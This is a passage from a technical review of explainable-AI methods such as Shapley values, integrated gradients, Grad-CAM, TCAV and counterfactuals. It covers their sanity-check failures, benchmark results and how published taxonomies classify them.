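Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low savings, and 80% of these also have a low income. In the other half, only 20% have a low income. A decision tree splits on savings first and then income, and predicts default only if both are low. For an applicant with low savings and a low income, the path-dependent version attributes 0.45 to savings and 0.15 to income, because low savings already make a low income likely. The interventional version attributes 0.30 to each. Both calculations are exact, and both sets of values add up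 to 0.60, but a clerk's conclusion about what hurt the applicant most may depend on which set the clerk sees.

### Gradients and relevance in neural networks

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so a program can calculate the gradient, the slope of the output for each feature, in one pass back through the network. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. For example, a network's predicted risk might rise from 20% to 60% as debts go from 30% to 40% of income, then stay level. For an applicant with debts at 45% of income, the slope for debt is zero, even though her debts are the reason for her high risk.

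Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of the features, to the actual case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. With a baseline of 20% debts, the average slope is 1.6 points of risk per point of debt. Multiplying this slope by the 25-point difference from the baseline attributes 40 points of risk to her debts.

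Integrated gradients often come close to Shapley values, but they also depend on the network's outputs between the baseline and the case. Suppose a represents the missed payment and b the high debts, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab gives the four outputs in the Shapley example, and integrated gradients match the Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20. Changing the last term to 0.20a²b leaves the four outputs and the Shapley values the same, but integrated gradients then give about 0.33 and 0.17. The difference comes entirely from how the network responds to intermediate values, such as half a missed payment. The method is useless for a random forest because the forest's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

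DeepLIFT uses differences instead of slopes. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on the baseline and divides the difference in the output among the inputs, layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides the output score itself. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.4 and 0.2. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, this division can produce huge numbers, so the ε-LRP variant adds a small number to the divisor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and ε-LRP can both amount to multiplying each input by its gradient. This holds when the baseline is zero and the network has no added constants and uses ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

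LRP needs extra rules for transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers. A transformer's attention layers calculate a weight for each word or image patch, then multiply it by the content of that word or patch. The ordinary LRP rule divides relevance among the parts of a sum and doesn't cover a product of two calculated quantities. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called AttnLRP, which gives half the relevance to the weights and half to the content. It also uses a straight-line approximation for the function that turns scores into weights.

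### Heat maps and concepts

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional image networks, which scan an image for patterns and record the locations of each pattern in a grid called a feature map. It takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and maps of 7 by 7, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map.

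A heat map might show that a network used a zebra's flank, but not whether it responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline. Researchers can find out by testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They collect images with stripes and random images without them, and record one layer's activity for each image. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the direction from "no stripes" towards "stripes" is the concept activation vector. The researchers then check, for many zebra photographs, whether moving the layer's activity slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it would, so 160 out of 200 gives a score of 0.8.

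Unlike a list of pixels, this score gives a global explanation in words the researcher chose. It measures how often stripes help, but not how much they help. It covers only the concepts that someone thought to test, and the example images can mislead. If most of the striped examples are animals, the vector may partly represent fur. Repeating the test with new random images helps to rule out scores that arise by chance. TCAV requires access to the layer's activity and its gradients, so someone who has only the network's predictions can't use it.

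### Explanations that need only queries

Counterfactual explanations need no such access. A program changes the applicant's data, queries the model and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the model's decision, x is the original case, x′ is the altered case, and d measures the distance between them. If a case has 30 yes-or-no features, a program can test every change to one or two of them in 465 queries, whether the model is a decision forest, a neural network or a secret formula.

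Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.50 or more. The applicant with a missed payment and high debts has a risk of 0.60. Without the missed payment it would be 0.20, and without the high debts 0.30, so either change would get her accepted. Her largest Shapley value is for the missed payment, which she can't undo, but she could still get accepted by paying off her debts.

One more query to the model shows whether a counterfactual is true of it, which is much easier than checking an attribution. The hard part is choosing the distance function d, because nobody knows how many pounds of savings should count as the same distance as a year in a job. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects several tests for counterfactuals, including how much they change the original case, how hard the change would be for the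 user, and whether the altered case resembles real training cases. A counterfactual that fails the last test can still be true of the model, but the bank would be telling the applicant to acquire a combination of features unlike those of real applicants.

### Randomising the model

A method can produce a convincing heat map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, even if it ignores the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, although it could only guess on new images. If a method's heat maps depend on what the network has learned, they should change in both tests.

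When the network's weights became random, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which deletes negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

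With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken an explanation of a randomized network for one of the trained network.

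Guided Backpropagation's failure depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case and passed the modified test, as plain gradients did. When an image contains only one object, the network and an edge detector may pick out the same thing. In another follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the explanations from DeepLIFT and the other methods that leave gradients unmodified all changed when the weights were randomized. The original failure therefore seems to come from modifying the gradients, and does not count against gradient methods in general.

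Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass a test of this sensitivity.

Many new methods have not been tested this way. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples as evidence, often a few pictures that looked right. Fifty-eight percent used quantitative tests, and 22% ran studies with people. Only 23% of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field where the method would be used.

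Even the quantitative tests often didn't measure whether an explanation was faithful to the model. Of the papers that used them, 73 tested only one property, most often coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. If a network recognises birds by the branches they sit on, a faithful heat map highlights the branches and scores badly for coherence.

### Failures that depend on the model's design

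Researchers can check an attribution directly if they know the correct scores. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks by hand to follow known rules and compared each method's scores with the correct ones. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores, so lower is better.

| Method | Conflicting features, hand-built | Conflicting features, trained | Meaningful zero, hand-built |
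|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 11.899 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.000 |

In the first test, one feature cancels another. For example, a normal temperature is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the hand-built network, this conflict switches off a hidden unit, so its gradient becomes zero and gradient methods attribute nothing to either feature. Trained networks probably spread the same rule over many units, some of which stay active. The failure is specific to neural networks and depends on how a particular network implements the rule. Shapley value sampling doesn't use the hidden units, and it does about equally well on the hand-built and trained networks.

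KernelSHAP estimates the same values as Shapley value sampling, so its large error isn't a flaw in Shapley values. Lee and colleagues blame the linear model that KernelSHAP fits, but with enough samples this fit would recover the exact values, so too few samples may be a better explanation. The last column shows a problem with multiplying the gradient by the input. A heart rate of zero is very informative, but the multiplication always gives it an attribution of zero.

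The methods' scores depend on how correctness is defined. Lee and colleagues defined it by replacing features with a baseline, usually zero, and another definition could change the ranking of the methods. Their benchmark also revealed a bug in Captum, a widely used library. Its version of DeepLIFT applied a correction to the wrong kind of output and gave large attributions to irrelevant features. Moving the correction to the right place reduced DeepLIFT's error from 62.9 to zero.

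For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. They then measured the share of attribution that went to that word. In the version that responded most reliably, the share was 1.00 for removing words one at a time, 0.67 for Shapley value sampling and 0.04 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from an empty token to the word, and the points in between do not correspond to any word. The test suits removal especially well because one word determines the response. If the prompt contained two trigger words and either was enough, removing one at a time would change nothing, so neither would receive any attribution.

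Attributions for features inside a language model can also disagree with experiments. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 such features with the effects of steering them, or directly changing their activity, as the circuit-tracing researchers did with Texas and California. Scores from Shapley-based attribution and integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28), so a high score was weak evidence that a feature mattered. The scores had no significant correlation with the direction of the effects.

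The design of an image network affects attributions just as much. Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight image networks, one convolutional and seven wholly or partly based on transformers. AttnLRP worked on only one of the seven, because its software has no rules for the newer kinds of attention. To test the other methods, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, as a random pixel does about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box for 98% of images on the convolutional network, but for only 55% on a transformer with linear attention. This form of attention needs less computation, and it gave every cell of the last grid information about the whole image. The average correlation between the rankings of methods on different networks was 0.35, so the best method on one network may do badly on another.

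The networks also differed in size, which may explain part of the drop. The box is also easier to hit than the object itself. When the researchers measured how much of each heat map lay on the object, Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on the convolutional network and 0.27 on the transformer, and no method they tested scored above 0.60 on any network. A low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, though, since the network may be using the background.

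Lee and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a small transformer to identify shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background didn't help identify the shape, about 95% of the attribution for the convolutional network fell on the shape, compared with about 70% for the transformer. When the background did help, the convolutional network's share dropped to about half. Attributions can therefore reveal a network's reliance on a shortcut. It is hard to tell whether the 30% that fell outside the shape for the transformer was an error in the attribution methods or whether the network used the background even when it didn't help.

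### Failures of attribution as such

Some problems occur with any type of model. For example, attribution methods can disagree even about a weighted sum. Suppose a score is 3a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient ranks a first, because its weight is 3 and b's is 1. Input times gradient ranks b first, because b contributes 10 to the score and a only 3. Both rankings are right, but a single "importance" number can't convey both how sensitive the score is to a feature and how much the feature contributes to it.

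Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted for the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

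The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. On seven-feature data about criminal defendants, the methods often agreed fairly well about the top five features, but some agreement was guaranteed, since any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large segments. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, when they scored single pixels.

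Disagreement between feature attribution methods was similar for a neural network and logistic regression, or stronger for the neural network, so complexity may make it worse without being the only cause. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who worked with such methods how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

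Deletion tests, which remove features to see which attribution method is right, share TreeSHAP's problem with missing features. If a researcher deletes the most important pixels in a photograph of a black cat by painting them black, the image changes very little, so the cat seems not to matter. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same flaw, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

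A developer can also design a method to do well in these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one that optimises the scores from deleting pixels and putting them back. It ranked first among nine methods on three image networks and fifth on another. The first-place results are partly to be expected, since the method optimises the kind of score that the test measures.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons attributions fail. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that remove words give the model incomplete texts unlike those it was trained on, so its response may be meaningless. Developers can avoid the second problem by training the model on texts with missing words, but they have to do so before anyone asks for an explanation.

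Even when a model handles missing features well, the test needs a criterion for a good explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when the model has only the chosen features, so a lower value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so a higher value is better. Infidelity compares the changes in the output that the attributions predict with the actual changes.

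Suppose the refused applicant has also just changed jobs, which raises her risk to 0.80. As before, the risk is 0.30 with only the missed payment and 0.20 with only the high debts, so the missed payment is the better explanation by sufficiency. Her risk would be 0.70 without the missed payment and 0.40 without the high debts, so the debts are the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that people must justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. If the applicant wants to know what to change, comprehensiveness is the better guide here, because paying off her debts would bring her risk below the bank's limit of 0.50, but having the bank overlook the missed payment would not.

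## Where published taxonomies agree and disagree

Published taxonomies of explanation methods agree on three broad distinctions but much less on finer ones. If the methods fell into natural groups, researchers sorting them independently would classify each one the same way, so comparing taxonomies is a rough test of how well the field can be sorted. The test is rough because researchers read each other's work, and some of their agreement may come from that.

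### Sorting by problem

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) classifies methods first by the problem they solve. It defines four problems by what the method receives and what it returns. In the table, b is the opaque model and D is a data set.

| Problem | Receives | Returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and D | A readable model that imitates b everywhere | TREPAN |
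| Outcome explanation | b and D | A readable local imitation of b, and from it a reason for one prediction | LIME |
| Inspection | b and D | A picture or text about how b behaves | A graph of predicted risk against debts |
| Transparent design | D only | A readable model | CORELS |

Within each problem, they group papers by the form of the explanation, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and then by the type of opaque model. They also label each paper with the type of data. A bank that wants a decision tree to explain its neural network can go straight to the relevant papers.

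The definitions fit some methods badly. A counterfactual seems to belong under outcome explanation, but it doesn't meet that definition, which requires a readable local model that imitates b. It can tell an applicant that she would have been accepted with £3,000 less debt, but it can't predict the decision for anyone else. TCAV's score describes how a whole network responds to a concept such as stripes, but it doesn't imitate the network either, so TCAV has to go under inspection.

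Guidotti and colleagues discuss model size but don't classify by it. The papers they reviewed used size as a stand-in for complexity and measured it in different ways, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. For rule lists, the usual measure is the total number of conditions. This overstates the work for a person whose case matches the first rule, so Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions checked per case may be a more accurate measure.

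They also raise two questions that they leave out of the scheme because too little had been written about them. One is whether the user can query the opaque model freely or has only a fixed set of its past decisions. The other is whether the user knows all the features the model uses. Both matter in practice. For example, TREPAN needs free queries, so an outsider who has only a bank's past decisions can't use it, even if it otherwise suits the problem.

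Three years later, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) rearranged the same taxonomy by type of data. This is convenient for someone who works only with images. But LIME works on tables, text and images, so it belongs in all three categories.

### Properties, trees and output formats

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list 36 properties and propose that every method come with a sheet describing it on each one. Nine properties are functional, such as the models the method works on, and ten are operational, such as the intended audience. Eleven concern usability, four concern safety, and two concern how the developers validated the method.

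The long list includes things that shorter schemes miss. For example, suppose a bank refuses an applicant because she has three loans, and repaying any one of them would be enough for approval. All three loans are equally good reasons, but Sokol and Flach report that people find the most recent one the most natural. Another example, from the safety group, is that a counterfactual can reveal the exact thresholds in a rule-based model, which a company may want to keep secret.

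Some taxonomies add categories between the usual extremes. A cohort explanation covers a subgroup, so it falls between a local explanation and a global one. A method that works for a class of models, such as all linear models, falls between model-specific and model-agnostic.

Some of the 36 properties conflict. For example, an explanation should agree with what the user already believes, but it should also tell her something new. Other properties depend on the software as much as on the method, so Sokol and Flach want each sheet to state which of the two it describes. Lee and colleagues found an error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. A sheet about the published method would have been correct, but a user of the software would still have got wrong attributions.

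Arrieta and colleagues, whose survey turned Lipton's three kinds of transparency into levels, arrange methods in a tree. They first separate models that explain themselves from post-hoc methods, then divide the post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. They divide both of these into explanations by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanations and local explanations, with a few extra groups for model-specific methods. Vilone and Longo (2021) pay more attention to the output format, which can be numbers, rules, text, visuals or a mixture. They consider numbers better suited to experts than to laypeople.

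*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) summarises several more surveys. Adadi and Berrada (2018) proposed a taxonomy of methods and named four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to control a system, to improve it and to discover something new. Schwalbe and Finzel (2024) reviewed existing surveys and merged their taxonomies into one they call complete, which covers the problem, the explainer and the metrics for evaluating it.

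Including the metrics is an improvement, because a method's place in Guidotti and colleagues' scheme doesn't show whether the method has passed any test. But merging taxonomies can't settle which one is right when they classify a method differently.

### What eleven taxonomies share

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He chose papers he considered representative and did not search systematically. He knew of six taxonomies from 2021 alone.

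He found only three distinctions that run through the whole group:

- Stage: the model explains itself, or a post-hoc method explains it after training.
- Applicability: a post-hoc method is model-specific or model-agnostic.
- Scope: an explanation is local or global.

Some authors call a model that explains itself "transparent", and others call it "ante-hoc" explainable. Speith prefers "ante-hoc" because "transparent", in its everyday sense, also describes a neural network whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody understands the network.

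Most schemes do not classify models by size, so they put a decision tree with 4,096 leaves in the same category as one with five. Size still limits the first shared distinction. Speith notes that authors count decision trees, rules and additive models as explainable only while they are not too large.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Below these distinctions, the papers went in four directions. The last column gives the readers that Speith recommends each approach to.

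| Approach | What it sorts by | Typical categories | Papers | Suggested readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How the method gets information from the model | Perturbing inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | 1 | Developers of new methods |
| Result | What the method produces | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | 1 | People choosing a method for an application |
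| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions | Stage, applicability, scope | 5 | People who want an overview of the field |
| Mixed | Parts of the other three, in one tree | Simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | 4 | Newcomers |

Speith bases these recommendations on his own judgement and did not test them on readers. The last one is doubtful, because newcomers are the least likely to notice a problem he describes later in the paper. He warns that mixed taxonomies "should be treated with caution", because they suggest that each method belongs in only one place.

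### One method under several headings

Speith looked up well-known methods in the taxonomies that classify them. The table shows six of his examples. SHAP is the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

| Method | Headings in different surveys |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature-oriented; feature relevance; feature importance |
| LIME | Surrogate model; simplification; feature importance |
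| Counterfactuals | Local explanation; example-based explanation |
| TCAV | Concept model; meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based; leveraging structure |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based; local perturbations |

Most of these conflicts are less serious than they look. The three headings for SHAP mean the same thing. So do the first two for LIME, since "simplification" usually refers to a surrogate model. The third describes another aspect of LIME, because the weights of the surrogate it builds are feature scores. Counterfactuals are local in scope and take the form of an example, so both of their headings are correct.

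TCAV is harder to classify, and the two surveys put it under headings with no obvious connection. One groups it by its subject, the concepts that people choose. The other groups it with methods that combine several explanations into one, presumably because its score pools results from many images.

McDermid and colleagues (2021) and Samek and Müller (2019) both classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients by how they work, but their classifications contradict each other. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbation, and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure.

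DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both use altered inputs and the network's internal structure. DeepLIFT's baseline amounts to an altered input, but the method then works back through the network's units. Integrated gradients computes gradients from the network's structure, but at many altered inputs. The surveys differ about which characteristic is essential, so one classifies DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and the other classifies integrated gradients as one. Either survey would mislead a reader who takes "perturbation" to mean that queries are enough, since both methods normally need access to the network's internals.

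The mixed taxonomies can also mislead readers by listing their four lowest categories side by side, as if a method could belong to only one. Simplification and feature relevance are kinds of result, visual is a format, and local is a scope, so the categories can overlap. A Grad-CAM heat map, for example, is visual and local and shows feature relevance. Speith thinks LIME could plausibly go in all four. He found that only one of the four mixed surveys explicitly states that a method can have several places.

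Two of the four taxonomies also exclude visual and local explanations from their model-specific methods. Grad-CAM is a counterexample to both exclusions because it works only on certain networks and produces a picture that explains one prediction.

### Three remedies

Speith's first remedy is a combined taxonomy. It keeps stage, applicability and scope, and adds functioning, result, output format, problem type and input data type as separate dimensions. A method can have more than one value on a dimension. In this taxonomy, LIME is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. It works by perturbation, and its result is both a surrogate and a set of feature scores.

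DeepLIFT and integrated gradients could likewise count as using both perturbation and structure. That removes the contradiction, but it gives the two methods the same entry, so a reader can't tell how they differ. Speith also puts counterfactuals and TCAV together under feature relevance, although a counterfactual is about the applicant's own data and TCAV is about a concept that a researcher defined. He suggests adding subcategories for such cases, but admits that existing taxonomies agree even less about subcategories than about the main categories.

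The second remedy is a searchable database of methods, which could start from Sokol and Flach's fact sheets. The third is a decision tree for people choosing a method. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or has yet to be built, and the same method could appear at several endpoints. Speith adds that different fields may need different trees, since some methods might be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

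He also considers sorting methods by fidelity, and expects model-specific methods to do better because they use the model's internals. The evidence on heat maps only partly supports this. Guided Backpropagation uses a network's internals but did badly in Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. Fidelity is worth recording, but someone has to measure it for each method and model.

### A 2025 proposal and a scheme for pathology

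In *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity*, Dib and Capus (2025) classify methods on three axes: intrinsic or extrinsic, specific or agnostic, and local or global. These are Speith's three shared distinctions with one pair renamed. Dib and Capus present their scheme as an advance on taxonomies that use only one or two axes, but Speith had already found five papers built around all three.

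Dib and Capus introduce a strict separation between interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the model itself, and explainability, meaning that a method can justify the model's decisions. However, their summary table lists LIME as an example of explainability in one part and of interpretability in another. They acknowledge that LIME blurs the boundary and that their categories are not always mutually exclusive.

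Dib and Capus's demonstration also shows that classifying a method correctly does not establish whether its explanations are accurate. They trained a logistic regression on records of 569 breast tumours and used LIME to explain one of its predictions. Both the regression and LIME's surrogate model classified the tumour as benign, although it was malignant, and Dib and Capus call the explanation faithful because the two models agreed. But they name three features as the main drivers of the regression's prediction, and only one of them is among the five in LIME's explanation. The label "local, agnostic, extrinsic" is correct for LIME regardless of how accurate those five features are. They acknowledge that the scheme leaves out fidelity, stability and computational demands.

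*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three axes, named stage, type and scope, for software that examines images of tissue. It reviews over 100 studies and classifies 21 methods. Twelve of the methods are model-specific, eight are model-agnostic, and SHAP is both, because it has versions of each kind.

They describe the axes as independent, but this can't be quite right. An intrinsic method uses the model itself as the explanation, so it can't be model-agnostic. All three intrinsic methods in their table are model-specific, and so are all four in Dib and Capus's. Only six of the eight combinations of the three two-way axes are therefore usable. Speith avoided the problem by applying the specific-or-agnostic distinction only to post-hoc methods.

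Scope is also hard to classify because, as Dib and Capus point out, an explanation can be local in one context and global in another. For example, an image of a tissue slide is so large that programs cut it into thousands of patches. An explanation of the whole slide is local compared with an explanation of the whole patient population, but it is an overview compared with an explanation of a single patch. Innani and colleagues define two levels of scope in one place and add a middle level for slides and regions in another.

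Innani and colleagues also divide the methods into five families. Two, backpropagation and perturbation, describe how a method works. The other three describe what an explanation is made of, which can be features, concepts or examples. Speith's objection to mixed taxonomies applies again, since integrated gradients works by backpropagation and produces scores for features. However, this taxonomy does put DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in the same family, backpropagation.

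The most practical part of the scheme starts from five questions that a pathologist might ask:

1. Where did the model focus?
2. How much did each feature contribute?
3. Does this region really influence the decision?
4. Why did the model decide this way, in terms of concepts or similar cases?
5. What would change the prediction?

A Grad-CAM map is a reasonable answer to the first question, but not to the third. For the third, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the highlighted region or filling it in with neighbouring tissue, then checking whether the prediction changes. They prefer these changes to a black square, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. The choice of method also depends on access to the model. A hospital that buys a closed commercial program can't compute gradients, so it has to use methods that need only queries. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting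 results from at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describing where they disagree, which is good advice outside pathology too.

### Eight methods in three groupings

Sorting methods by model size, extraction and model type is not an established scheme. Size comes mainly from research on what people can follow, extraction from 1990s work on neural networks, and model type from general surveys of XAI. Among the schemes above, Sokol and Flach's list comes closest to combining the three. It has entries for an explanation's brevity, whether the explanation draws on the model's internals, and which models a method works on, but these are scattered among 36 properties.

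The table applies the three groupings to eight methods. An asterisk marks a cell that someone could reasonably fill in differently.

| Method | Size: what the reader takes in | Extraction: how the explanation comes out of the model | Model type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOSDT | One tree, counted in leaves | None; the tree is the model* | Decision trees |
| EBM | All its curves and surfaces* | None; the graphs are the model | Additive models |
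| TREPAN | One tree of up to 15 tests* | Queries about all kinds of cases | Neural networks* |
| DeepRED | A set of rules, which can be long | Rules for each layer, then merged | Neural networks |
| LIME | A few non-zero coefficients per case* | Queries near one case | Any |
| TreeSHAP | One score per feature and case | Calculation from the branches* | Trees and sums of trees |
| Integrated gradients | One score per feature and case | Slopes between a baseline and the case* | Neural networks |
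| Counterfactuals | One or more changed features per case | Queries about altered versions of the case* | Any |

The size column is ambiguous because a method has no fixed size. An EBM can have a few dozen graphs or, like Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, thousands. Size also depends on what is counted, since one of TREPAN's tests can contain several conditions. LIME's explanation for one applicant is short, but a regulator checking 1,000 applicants has to read 1,000 weighted sums.

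Size can also be measured for either the explanation or the model it explains. TREPAN, for example, produces a small tree to describe a network that may be huge. The table gives the size of the explanation because that is what the reader has to understand. Someone choosing a method for a given network would also care about the model's size, since it affects how long the calculation takes.

GOSDT's entry in the extraction column depends on its training data. It is an extraction method, like TREPAN, when it is trained on an opaque model's predictions, but not when it is trained on real outcomes, because then there is no other model to extract from. The surveys again disagree about whether integrated gradients use the model's structure or perturb its inputs.

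The word "extraction" is also debatable for TreeSHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals, since it usually means deriving rules or a tree that can make predictions in place of the network. A list of scores can't do that, nor can a counterfactual such as owing £3,000 less. A reader using that definition strictly would leave these three cells empty.

Methods are easiest to classify by model type, with only one doubtful cell. Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN for neural networks, but it only needs to query the model, so it would work equally well on a random forest. It is model-specific if classified by its purpose, but model-agnostic if classified by its requirements. Classifying by requirements is more useful to users, who need to know whether the method will run on their model.

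### What these groupings leave out

Methods with nearly identical rows can serve different purposes. LIME and counterfactuals both query any model about one case and return a short explanation, but a refused applicant who wants to apply again needs the counterfactual. The three columns would not lead her to it, but Innani and colleagues' five questions would.

The output format is also missing. A program can display TREPAN's result as a tree or a table without changing any cell in its row. The experiment by Huysmans and colleagues suggests this choice affects readers. Sokol and Flach, and Vilone and Longo, treat the format as a separate property.

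The audience is harder to add because it isn't a property of the method. Paterakis and colleagues distinguish domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and have collected 112 questions that these groups may ask. They object that most surveys deal only with explanations of a model's predictions. A road-safety manager, for example, may also want to know whether the data are reliable under all conditions or how good the model is. None of the eight methods is designed to answer either question.

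Paterakis and colleagues suggest that a large language model could choose suitable techniques and turn their output into text for each kind of user. This might help with the wording, but a fluent summary can leave out or distort what the method found. Users would therefore need evidence that the text is faithful to the explanation and that the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Choosing a scheme

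The three shared distinctions are a better starting point for newcomers than a large taxonomy tree, because they are few and most authors accept them. Each is best learned as a separate question about a method, and some methods will have two answers to a question.

Someone who has to explain an existing model can use Guidotti and colleagues' four problems to narrow the choice of methods, then check whether each remaining method needs queries, gradients or the full model. The extraction and model-type columns also help with this choice. The size column is more useful to the person who will read the explanation, or to a manager deciding whether anyone could realistically read it.

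A regulator or buyer comparing two finished products needs more detail, so 36 properties are not too many. A completed fact sheet would describe how the developers tested the method, whom they designed it for and what it might reveal about the training data. A doctor looking at a patient's slide has little use for these details. A scheme that starts from her question serves her better, provided that somebody has already checked the recommended method on the model she is using.
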